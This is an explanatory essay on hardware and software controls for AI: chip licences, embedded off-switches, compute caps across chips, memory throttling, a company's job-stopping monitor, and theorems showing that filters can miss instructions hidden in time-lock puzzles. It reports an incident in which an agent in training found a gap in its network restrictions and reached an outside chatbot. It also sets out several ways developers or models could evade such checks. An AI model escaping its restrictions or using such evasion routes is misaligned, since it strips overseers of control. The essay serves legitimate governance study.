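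Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. But if an AI turns an English request into pages of formal logic, someone has to judge whether the logic means the same as the request. No proof can settle that, because one side of the comparison is an idea in a person's head. So an untrusted AI can't safely have the final say on what the proof must show, even though it can safely write the proof.

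### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

The rule in Necula and Lee's example needed three premises about addresses. A rule that a program must be "harmless to people" would need definitions of harm and of people, and a model of how the program's output affects them. Even much simpler ideas, such as what counts as a picture of a dog, are hard to define formally. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula for which combinations of those numbers show a dog. The best definition available is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. A proof that used it would show only that the program agrees with the network, even where the network is wrong.

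Russell accepts that requiring a general proof of safety is not feasible for now. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to the Senate that December, he calls "safe" too ill-defined and proposes requiring proof that a system will not do a few clearly unacceptable things: copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He says meeting these requirements would be necessary for safety but not sufficient.

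Some limits are much closer to being provable than others. A rule that a program may never send its own weight file over the network is fairly easy to formalise, though it would miss a copy that had first been scrambled or split up. A rule against defamation depends on whether a statement about a living person is true, which analysing the code cannot reveal.

Proving that a DNA machine will never produce anything harmful is harder still, because it requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple bacterial cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. A model of the body would also need accurate starting data. In 2024 scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 million gigabytes. *Formal Verification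 is Overrated*, a talk on these proposals, says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A fair reply is that proofs don't always require simulation. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy for ever. If that energy is 4 units and the spring's stiffness is 2, the stored energy ½ × 2 × *x*², where *x* is the weight's distance from its resting point, can never exceed 4, so *x* can never exceed 2. We can prove this for all future time without calculating the weight's path. Engineers likewise build reliable bridges without modelling every atom, and a computer could check that a new bridge follows their design rules.

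But those rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a plan that satisfied every rule and failed in a way they don't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro have hostile and very capable designers in mind, so the bridge example supports using proofs against mistakes more than it supports using them against sabotage. Also, nobody has found a law like conservation of energy for how a virus affects a person or how a paragraph affects its readers.

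A more modest version of the DNA proposal is easier to defend. The machine would make only sequences signed by a biosafety authority, and the proof would show that the control software never starts the machine without a valid signature. This could be very useful, but it replaces a rule about content with a rule about permission, and a committee would decide which sequences are dangerous.

Even then, the proof describes a design, and someone has to confirm that the physical machine matches it. Attestation can identify the firmware, but a factory could have altered the circuits underneath. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a hidden component slowly charges up whenever the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. They list detecting such changes and building sensors that a proof can rely on among the unsolved problems.

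### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro believe that solving these problems is worth enormous expense because nothing else will work. They start from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

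The theorem is sound, but I don't think it supports such a strong conclusion. It shows that a proof exists, but not that anyone can find it. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so a true property might have no proof short enough to write down. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of danger. The theorem also doesn't show that the assumptions describe the real world, or that the property is the one people care about.

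The talk on formal verification supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. It also says that a developer who gave up general-purpose AI for verified programs would be uncompetitive. A universal hardware requirement is meant to remove this competitive disadvantage by binding every developer at once. But the requirement would have to either ban most current AI or demand proofs so limited that current AI could pass.

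Proofs look far more promising for the governor's own software, which is small and which its designers can write with verification in mind. Its rules are about signatures, dates and counters, so proving that the firmware never runs a job after its licence expires, or never resets the operation count without a valid signature, would not require a theory of harm or a model of the human body.

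## How would a chip enforce a licence or a computing cap?

A chip can enforce a licence by checking a signature and counting down an allowance, without assessing whether a use is harmful. A cap on the computation used for a single AI model is harder to enforce, because thousands of chips share the work. James Petrie, a hardware governance researcher, has written or co-written detailed designs for both.

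### A licence that runs out

The simplest design is offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chip company could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and states an allowance. A regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can get the file by any route and load it. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in just under six days.

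When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the signature matches the regulator's public key, that the licence is for this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. If the licence passes, the chip stores the new serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it won't calculate anything until it finds one.

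A designer could meter something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists arithmetic operations, energy, traffic to memory and traffic between chips as alternatives. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that many of them are working on one model. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and regulations based on running time are simple to write. But a chip waiting for data then uses up its licence as fast as a busy one.

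The regulator switches a chip off by no longer issuing licences for it, so the chip stops when its allowance runs out. This doesn't require a shutdown command, which an owner could block by unplugging a cable. The owner also can't forge a new licence, because each one is signed.

### Why the chip picks a random number

The serial number stops an owner from reusing an old licence only if the chip keeps a reliable record of the licences it has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory before loading a licence, run the chip until the allowance is gone, restore the copy and load the same licence again. Fuses on the chip that can change state only once would make a safer record, but Petrie thinks only tens or hundreds may be free. If a chip had 100 spare fuses, used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days,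 which would limit how quickly a regulator could cut an owner off.

Alternatively, the chip can generate a new random number, called a nonce, whenever it needs a licence. The owner sends the nonce to the regulator, who signs it together with the allowance, and the chip accepts only a signature on the nonce it has just generated. Attestation works similarly, except that the inspector chooses the nonce.

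In the toy signature scheme described earlier, the signature on 5 was 14. Suppose the chip picks 5, and the owner unlocks it by loading 14. Next week the chip picks 8. If the owner loads 14 again, the check (cube the signature, divide by 33 and keep the remainder) still gives 5 instead of 8, so the chip stays off. The correct signature is now 2, since 2 cubed is 8. With a full-sized key, only the regulator could work out the new signature.

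A chip choosing from only 33 numbers would soon repeat one, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 different 128-bit numbers. If a million chips each used 2,000 licences a day for five years, they would use 3.65 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new number matched any of those would still be only about 1 in 10^26.

The random number also ties the licence to one chip, because any other chip will have generated a different number, and it leaves the owner little to stockpile. But the chip now needs a new licence from the regulator every time it starts, because it loses any unused allowance when the power goes off. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new licences to return to full speed. The regulator could sign licences automatically for chips it had approved in advance.

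### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block has its own random number generator, its own circuit for checking signatures and its own allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block permits.

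Each block also does a small job that the chip can't work without. For example, it might send a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong. Disabling one block gains an attacker very little, because thousands of others still need licences. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker has to succeed only once.

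The blocks take up little space. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds about 70 transistors, so each block has fewer than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Fitting them in could still complicate the layout, and a faulty block might stop a customer with a valid licence.

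Every block needs its own random number, which adds to the data the chip must send out. A 128-bit number is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes each time they renewed their licences. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which would match a chip with several hundred blocks. Either amount is easy to transmit, but some secure data centres have no outside connection, and their security staff can't easily tell a file of random numbers from encrypted secrets.

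These blocks make the licence harder to evade, but the chip still runs until its allowance is gone. Petrie suggests that later versions could accept licences for a particular model or an approved type of work. A block that only directs packets would need much more information to enforce such a licence.

### Why an allowance is not a cap on a model

Suppose a government wants to stop anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates how much computation a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the number of seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and training uses 40% of it, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would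 take about 29 days.

Each chip in the 10,000-chip run does only 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the total, so a limit of 10^26 on each chip would not stop the run. The regulator could give each chip an allowance of 10^22 FLOP, but that would limit the owner's total use, not the size of a model. A company that used up its allowance answering customers' questions would have to stop, even if it had trained nothing. Two companies with full allowances could pool them to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

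Cloud companies could add up each customer's computation from their billing records, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes. But a customer could split a training run between several companies, so the companies would have to share their records. A developer with its own data centre could misreport what it was doing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, when it is using the whole facility for one large training run.

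A cruder option, which doesn't require the hardware to count operations, is to limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe fixed pods, in which chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. They also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and a regulator sets the maximum number. If the limit were 256 chips, the 10^26 run would take about 31 years. But this works only if developers can't train a model across many pods over slow links. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

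### What a guarantee processor adds

To limit the model itself, the hardware must track results as they move between chips. This is one aim of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a concept developed by the researcher David Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

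*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) expands this into a full design. The accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor sit inside a secure enclosure. If someone tries to break in, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator. However, Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

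The guarantee processor could use several kinds of evidence. It could read the accelerator's memory and copy a model's weights for a later audit. The accelerator's instructions show which calculations it has to do, network traffic shows which chips are working together, and built-in counters record the number of operations. Power use reveals less about the work, but it is hard to fake without altering the hardware, so it is a useful check on the other evidence.

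An owner who controls the component that supplies a reading can falsify the reading. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", which puts the guarantee processor on the only route by which data enters or leaves the accelerator. The processor can then record or block data without relying on the accelerator. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with neighbouring chips would take about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting all data passing between the H100 and its own memory would take about 11%, which is one reason to put the interlock further out.

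The developer might also lie about what the accelerator is calculating. One of Petrie and Aarne's remedies is to make the developer declare each operation, such as "multiply table A by table B and store the result as C". The guarantee processor then recalculates randomly chosen parts of the results. If 1% of the results were false, checking 500 at random would give the processor a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false result.

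With this evidence, a guarantee processor could limit the number of operations in a training run, the amount of training data or the number of linked chips. It might also detect whether a developer was using a particular training method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It could halt training unless the developer regularly ran a certain safety test, or allow a large model's weights to be sent only to other sealed devices that keep the model's filters switched on. A regulator could also require a licence for very large runs while exempting smaller jobs, which isn't possible with a simple offline licence.

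### Counting operations without counting them twice

A single running total overcounts when chips pass results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

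Petrie and Aarne's solution is to keep a separate entry for each chip. If chip A has done 2,000 FLOP and chip B has done 1,000, A's message carries the entry "A: 2,000", and B replies with "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A keeps the higher of the two figures for itself, which here are the same, and adds B's entry, making a total of 3,000. If A then does another 500 FLOP, its entry rises to 2,500, and B replaces the old figure when it next receives data from A. The higher figure already includes the lower one because a chip's count only goes up during a session.

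For the 10^26 run, the list would have 10,000 entries of roughly 30 bytes each, or about 300 kilobytes in total. A million chips would need 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider these sizes insignificant because accelerators typically exchange gigabytes of data. After about 290 days, the entries would add up to 10^26 and the guarantee processors would block further training of that model.

The list also prevents developers from exceeding the cap by combining models. Suppose a company trains two models on different chips, using 6 × 10^25 FLOP for each, which keeps both runs under the cap. Each finished model carries a signed certificate containing its list, so if the company tries to merge the models on sealed chips, their lists merge too. The total is then 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap, so the guarantee processor blocks the merge.

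A developer might try to hide earlier work by stopping just below the cap and saving the weights without their certificate. It could then restart the chips with new counters and load the weights as if they were ordinary training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose recording a fingerprint of data that comes in from outside. Either an auditor would have to confirm that the data was genuine, or the developer would have to prove that it had existed for a certain time, such as three months. A developer who tried to reach 10^27 FLOP in ten runs would then have to wait nine times, or 27 months in total. The processor could accept small inputs, such as a user's question, without an explanation as long as it kept a running total of them.

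Some work would still go uncounted. A chip might run for hours generating training examples, produce none that are useful, and send nothing to the other chips, so its work would never appear on their lists.

A developer could also train ten separate networks with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, then use an ordinary program to pass each question to the most suitable one. The networks would exchange no data during training, so the hardware would record ten legal runs even though training the whole system took 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system this way would limit its capability. They also suggest that developers report basic facts about their training runs, so that regulators can look for many similar runs taking place at once.

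### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

In the FlexHEG design, a developer can prove that it obeyed a computing cap without showing the regulator what each chip contributed. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for the computation its chip contributes to training a model. Suppose the developer uses three groups of chips, which contribute 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP. A guarantee processor can check the receipts, add up the total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sign a statement confirming only that training took less than the cap of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator doesn't learn how many chips the developer used or how it designed the model. Since the regulator has to trust the processor that signed the statement, Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be open to inspection.

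Receipts can also show that a large training run did not take place. In 290 days, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could do 10^26 useful FLOP. If their receipts show 7 × 10^25 FLOP of inference and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of small training runs, and confirm that the chips were idle for the rest of the time, then those chips could not have done a large training run in secret.

This works only if the guarantee processor can calculate the answer. If the question is whether a model is "safe", a person may have to examine the detailed records. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could do this in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember.

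Another approach doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world rather than monitoring each accelerator. This would provide raw evidence for checking a developer's claims, but it wouldn't reveal chips that the developer had hidden elsewhere.

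### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough members of an approved group have signed them. If the group had seven members and the threshold were five, for example, the processor would check each signature, ignore duplicates and any from outsiders, and accept the update once it found five valid ones. Moving a limit within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole set of rules. An update could also change the group or the threshold, so the choice of signers is very important.

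An owner who dislikes a new rule may not install the update containing it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would tie licences to updates. Suppose version 8 of the rules lowers the computing cap. The next licence would require version 8, and a chip still using version 7 would stop when its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, the owner could delay the new cap for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for everyone.

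Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious device that would enforce all the rules by itself, without sending any information to an authority, and would reject any future update that undermined its owner's privacy. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. Unchangeable firmware would need an exact definition of terms such as "backdoor", and its designers would have to get it right the first time.

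A more modest protection for owners is a permanent set of basic rules that would let an unlicensed chip continue to do small or approved jobs. This would limit the regulator's power, but the regulator couldn't close a dangerous loophole in the rules without the owners' cooperation.

### What each design can enforce

The table compares the designs, including what each one cannot establish about the work.

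| Design | What it measures | What it can enforce | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Running time of one chip | The chip stops without a valid licence | What the chip is calculating, and for what purpose |
| Embedded off-switches | Operations permitted by each security block | The same rule, with thousands of separate checks | What the chip is calculating, and for what purpose |
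| FlexHEG | Operations, data and connections across many chips | Limits on a whole training run, and conditions on how a model is trained or used | What people intend to do with the results |

Offline licensing or embedded off-switches would be enough to stop smuggled chips from working, because the regulator only has to decide which chips to license. Enforcing a treaty that limits model size needs something like FlexHEG, which can track one training run across many chips.

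Even FlexHEG can't determine why someone is running a model. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for security flaws, which may look the same whether the aim is to fix or exploit them. A regulator could refuse to license a criminal gang's chips, but only if it knew the gang owned them.

A treaty would also have to deal with chips that lack these mechanisms, including many already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing based on firmware. If inspectors can't determine what the chips in a monitored building are doing, the paper proposes cutting power to the whole building as a last resort.

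## Could a chip slow a model down instead of switching it off?

A chip could slow a model down by giving it less fast memory or making it wait longer for data. Researchers at Princeton University have designed circuits that would do this, but have tested them only in simulation. The circuits would let an operator slow a model while investigating it, instead of halting the chip or cutting power to the building.

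Slowing a chip down could be useful when the operator isn't sure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a monitoring system raises 20 alerts, only one of which is a real threat, and each takes an hour to investigate. If the operator shuts the chips down during every investigation, harmless users lose 19 hours of service. If the operator halves the chips' speed instead, those users lose the equivalent of nine and a half hours, but the dangerous model keeps working at half speed for an hour.

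The losses a shutdown would cause also make people less willing to order one. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who says even a company with a working kill switch would have little incentive to use it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, adds that people might have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers a set of measures that can stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. A bill now before Congress would require developers to be able to throttle their models as well as stop them.

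Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose throttling when a model's intentions are unclear, so that other programs on the same chip can keep running. They reserve full shutdown for threats that are certain and severe. Their design is meant to withstand an AI agent that can run code and interfere with the operating system, perhaps with help from a person who has access to the chip. They place the throttle in circuits that no software can reach, and assume that neither the agent nor the person can alter those circuits.

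### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then writes the answer (decode). It can read all the prompt's tokens together, but it has to finish each token of an answer before starting the next. Operators usually have a chip write many users' answers at once to use it more efficiently. In Ma and Forzani's main tests, prefill handled 4,096 tokens together, while each decode step handled 128, one for each of 128 answers.

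Both phases multiply by the same weights, which are stored in the accelerator's main memory. The chip keeps recently used pieces of the weights in a cache, a smaller and faster memory shared by all its cores (the units that do the calculations). The software in the tests worked in blocks of 128 tokens, so the reading phase had 32 blocks that needed the same weights, and the chip could reuse each cached piece for all of them. The writing step had only one block, so it used each piece once and gained little from the cache.

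Suppose a program uses the same four pieces of data in the same order three times. When the cache is full, it drops the piece that has gone unused for longest. If the cache holds four pieces, the chip fetches each from main memory only once, for a total of four fetches. If it holds only two, each piece has been dropped by the time the program uses it again, so the chip makes 12 fetches. Reading a prompt is like this, while writing a response is more like using 12 different pieces once each, which takes 12 fetches with either cache.

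Adding delay has the opposite effect, slowing writing more than reading. The chip can fetch the next piece of data while it calculates with the current one, so each piece takes as long as the slower of the two jobs. Suppose a fetch takes 100 cycles, and calculating with each piece takes 1,000 cycles when reading but only 50 when writing. If the fetch time rises to 800 cycles, reading still takes 1,000 cycles per piece, but writing goes from 100 cycles per piece to 800, and the calculating circuits are idle for most of that time.

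### The four memory controls

Ma and Forzani used a program that models a chip's activity cycle by cycle to simulate an Nvidia A100, which is one generation older than the H100. They cut each resource in steps down to one-eighth of its normal level, or raised delays to eight times normal. They chose four controls from ten candidates. The table gives the effects of those four at the most extreme setting.

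| Control | How it works | Speed lost when reading | Speed lost when writing | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Closes 14 of every 16 cache slots to new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Cache delay | Holds up each request to the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not reported |
| Cache output | Limits how often the cache can send data | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
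| Core memory access | Lets each core use 4 of its 32 local memory banks at once | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

An 80% loss leaves one-fifth of the normal speed, so a ten-second answer would take 50 seconds. Each of the two strongest controls affects only one phase, so an operator would need both to slow a whole conversation that much.

The four controls need very little extra circuitry. Together they use 26,200 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. At roughly 30 transistors per flip-flop, that is less than a million transistors on a chip with 54 billion. The designs also use ideas from existing products, such as Intel processors that reserve parts of the cache for particular programs.

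Each control changes its setting in a single cycle, but the model takes longer to slow down. Cutting the cache takes the longest to have an effect, at 80,000 cycles, because old data in the closed slots stays usable until the program moves on to something else. On an A100, that is about 57 millionths of a second. (The paper mistakenly gives about 50 milliseconds.) Checking the signature on the throttle command would probably take longer than carrying it out.

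An operator could also combine controls. Two controls that each halve the speed would together cut it to a quarter if their effects were independent. Most pairs left more than a quarter, because a second bottleneck adds little delay when the chip is already held up by the first. But shrinking the cache and slowing the main memory together left less than a quarter when the model was processing input, since a smaller cache sends more requests to the main memory.

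The best control depends on what the chip is doing, and a busy service mixes reading and writing for many users. When Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens the chip handled together, cache delay worked best on small batches and the other three controls worked best on large ones. The change came somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

### Which work would the throttle spare?

Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language model, except for one simulation program that relies heavily on the cores' local memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal data network had the largest effect, cutting reading speed by 87%. Ma and Forzani rejected clock controls, however, as too indiscriminate.

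The throttle can therefore avoid slowing a weather model, but it can't distinguish a dangerous language model from a harmless one. All the cores share the cache, so restricting it slows every language model on the chip. The control on local memory could apply to selected cores if the operator knew which ones the suspect model was using, but it reduces writing speed by only 17%. In a data centre that mostly runs language models, much of the harmless work would slow down too.

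A throttle applied across a data centre could slow down people dealing with an emergency. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its engineers use a high-speed mode of its coding tool by default when something breaks, because a problem can get worse while they wait for an answer.

### What the simulation cannot show

Nobody has built these controls into a chip. Ma and Forzani ran the calculations on a real A100 only to see which parts of the chip each calculation used. They estimated the effect on complete models by adding up simulated times for the five main calculations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. For the longest calculations, they simulated the first two billion instructions and scaled up the result. The pattern was similar in all three models, which suggests it doesn't depend on one model's design.

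The percentages could be quite different on real hardware, especially on newer accelerators with larger memories. Ma and Forzani expect the general pattern to hold because newer chips have the same basic kinds of memory. But they simulated one chip, while a large model runs on many that constantly exchange results. Slowing one chip might hold up all the others, or the data centre's software might treat the slow chip as faulty and move the job elsewhere. The tests also covered only running finished models, not training them.

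A performance simulation also cannot test whether the throttle is secure. Ma and Forzani assume that software cannot reach the controls, but in a real product that would depend on how the manufacturer connected the controls to the rest of the chip.

### Is a slower model safer?

Ma and Forzani treat a model's capability as a combination of output quality and speed. A throttled model takes longer to give an equally good answer, unless its operator keeps up the speed by switching to a weaker model. They count either result as a reduction in risk. They also doubt that an AI could regain much speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt to the resources available. However, an agent whose work is easy to split up could recover its speed by using five throttled chips instead of one, so the throttle would have to cover every chip the agent could reach.

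Slowing a model helps most when the harm takes many quick actions and someone is using the extra time to stop it. Suppose an agent is trying to break into a computer system, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and the defenders need two hours to fix the flaw. At full speed, the agent makes 10,000 attempts in that time and has a 63% chance of getting in. At one-fifth speed, it makes 2,000 attempts and its chance falls to 18%. If nobody is fixing the flaw, the slower agent still reaches a 63% chance of getting in, but takes ten hours instead of two.

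Slowing a model down does very little when a single answer is enough to cause harm. Someone who asks how to make a poison would probably accept waiting 50 seconds instead of 10.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows both the use and the limits of slowing a model. An OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through. It took another three minutes for an employee to confirm having seen the alert. An automatic stop should have ended the training but failed to, so staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

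If the chips had dropped to one-fifth speed at the alert, the agent could have done only about 30 minutes' worth of computing in those two and a half hours. But the throttle would not have affected the first 12 minutes, and the outside chatbot would still have answered at full speed. If the throttle had depended on the same signal as the automatic stop, it might have failed too.

### Stopping one job instead of slowing a chip

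OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a different response, a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time.

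Control Room can stop one suspicious job and leave the rest running, so it protects harmless work better than a throttle that slows every language model on a chip. But it is software under the company's control, so it works only if the company wants to use it and the agent hasn't interfered with it. Ma and Forzani, by contrast, designed their throttle for an agent that may have taken over the software.

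The two systems also behave differently when communication fails. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until it is working again. A throttle that waits for a signed command leaves the chip at full speed if an attacker blocks the message. In Hall's article, Nitzberg suggests that each chip should instead need a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, to keep running. This resembles the expiring licences in Petrie's embedded off-switches. A designer could combine the ideas by having the chip drop to one-fifth speed when the message fails to arrive. A broken cable would then slow a hospital's AI system but not stop it.

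A hardware throttle would take effect several hundred thousand times faster than Control Room, but that speed would have mattered little in September, when the alert took 12 minutes and the response took hours. Someone or something has to judge the model before the throttle can respond, and Ma and Forzani leave that detection to other researchers. They mention two possible triggers: a classifier on the chip, which would need advances in understanding how models work internally, or a signed command from a trusted authority.

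A graded response does less harm when the judgement behind it is wrong, but it requires a finer judgement. An off-switch only requires deciding whether to stop the model, while a throttle also requires deciding how much suspicion justifies halving its speed and how much more justifies cutting it by 80%. OpenAI already leaves part of that judgement to another AI model, a monitor that raises an alert or pauses the job depending on the level of risk.

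## Must the checker be as intelligent as the system it checks?

A chip that enforces a licence can be far simpler than the AI model it restrains. A chip that enforces a rule about harm has a harder job, because something has to work out what the model's output could lead to. That leads to an objection that looks circular:

1. To apply a content rule, such as "do not help to build a weapon", a checker must judge the likely consequences of a computation.
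2. A checker that is less capable than the system will miss some of the harm the system can do.
3. A checker that is as capable as the system is itself an advanced AI, so something has to check it too.

If all three statements are true, a content rule needs either a checker that misses some harm or an endless series of checkers.

Suppose an AI designs a new molecule and a chip has to check whether the molecule is poisonous. If the chip only compares it with a list of known poisons, it will miss a new one. A checker that could predict what any molecule does in the body would catch the new poison, but it could also be used to design poisons.

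None of the replies to this objection makes a general rule against harm workable, but several make narrower checks practical, and AI companies already run some of these checks.

### Harm that a filter cannot see

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned the claim about weak checkers into mathematics. Their main theorem is about a filter that reads prompts before they reach a model. It rests on five assumptions:

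- Some prompts make the model produce harmful output.
- Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- The filter's designers can try out prompts on the model, but the working filter does not have full access to the model's weights and design.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Secure time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that takes a set amount of computing to open. Opening one well-known kind means squaring a number over and over, perhaps a billion times, and keeping only a remainder each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed it up. The person who locks the message knows a shortcut and can get the final result almost at once.

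Under these assumptions, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones for some models. A harmful instruction can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

Two more theorems drop the condition about speed and instead assume that the model cooperates with a malicious user, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key. Even a slow and powerful filter then fails, as long as it cannot break standard encryption. Another theorem shows that letting the filter rewrite prompts, as well as block them, does not always help.

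A filter that reads the model's answers has more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that it has limits too. For every model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run and whose answers are harmful under some definition, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only when the harm is hard to recognise. Their example of such harm is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

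These theorems prove that some models cannot be made safe by external filters, but not that this is true of every model or of any model now in use. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

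The contrived case matters more for a hardware governor than for a company's own filter. A company that wants its filter to work has no reason to build a model that unlocks hidden instructions, but someone trying to get around a governor does, and could train a model to do it.

However, a governor may have access to more information than the filters in the theorems do. Once the model has unlocked an instruction, the instruction exists somewhere among the numbers on the chip. A guarantee processor might find it there, but it would need a way to read the model's internal activity.

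Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They argue that if a filter were as capable as the model and could be trusted, people could use the filter instead of the model. This argument is good when the two cost about the same to run, but weaker when the filter only has to catch one kind of harm, because it then doesn't need most of the model's abilities.

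### Why no checker can be perfect

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no checker, however intelligent, can correctly determine for every program and input whether running the program would harm people.

The proof treats harm as a single, clearly labelled instruction, so deciding what counts as harm is trivial. A program that runs another program and then carries out the harmful instruction does harm only if the other program finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

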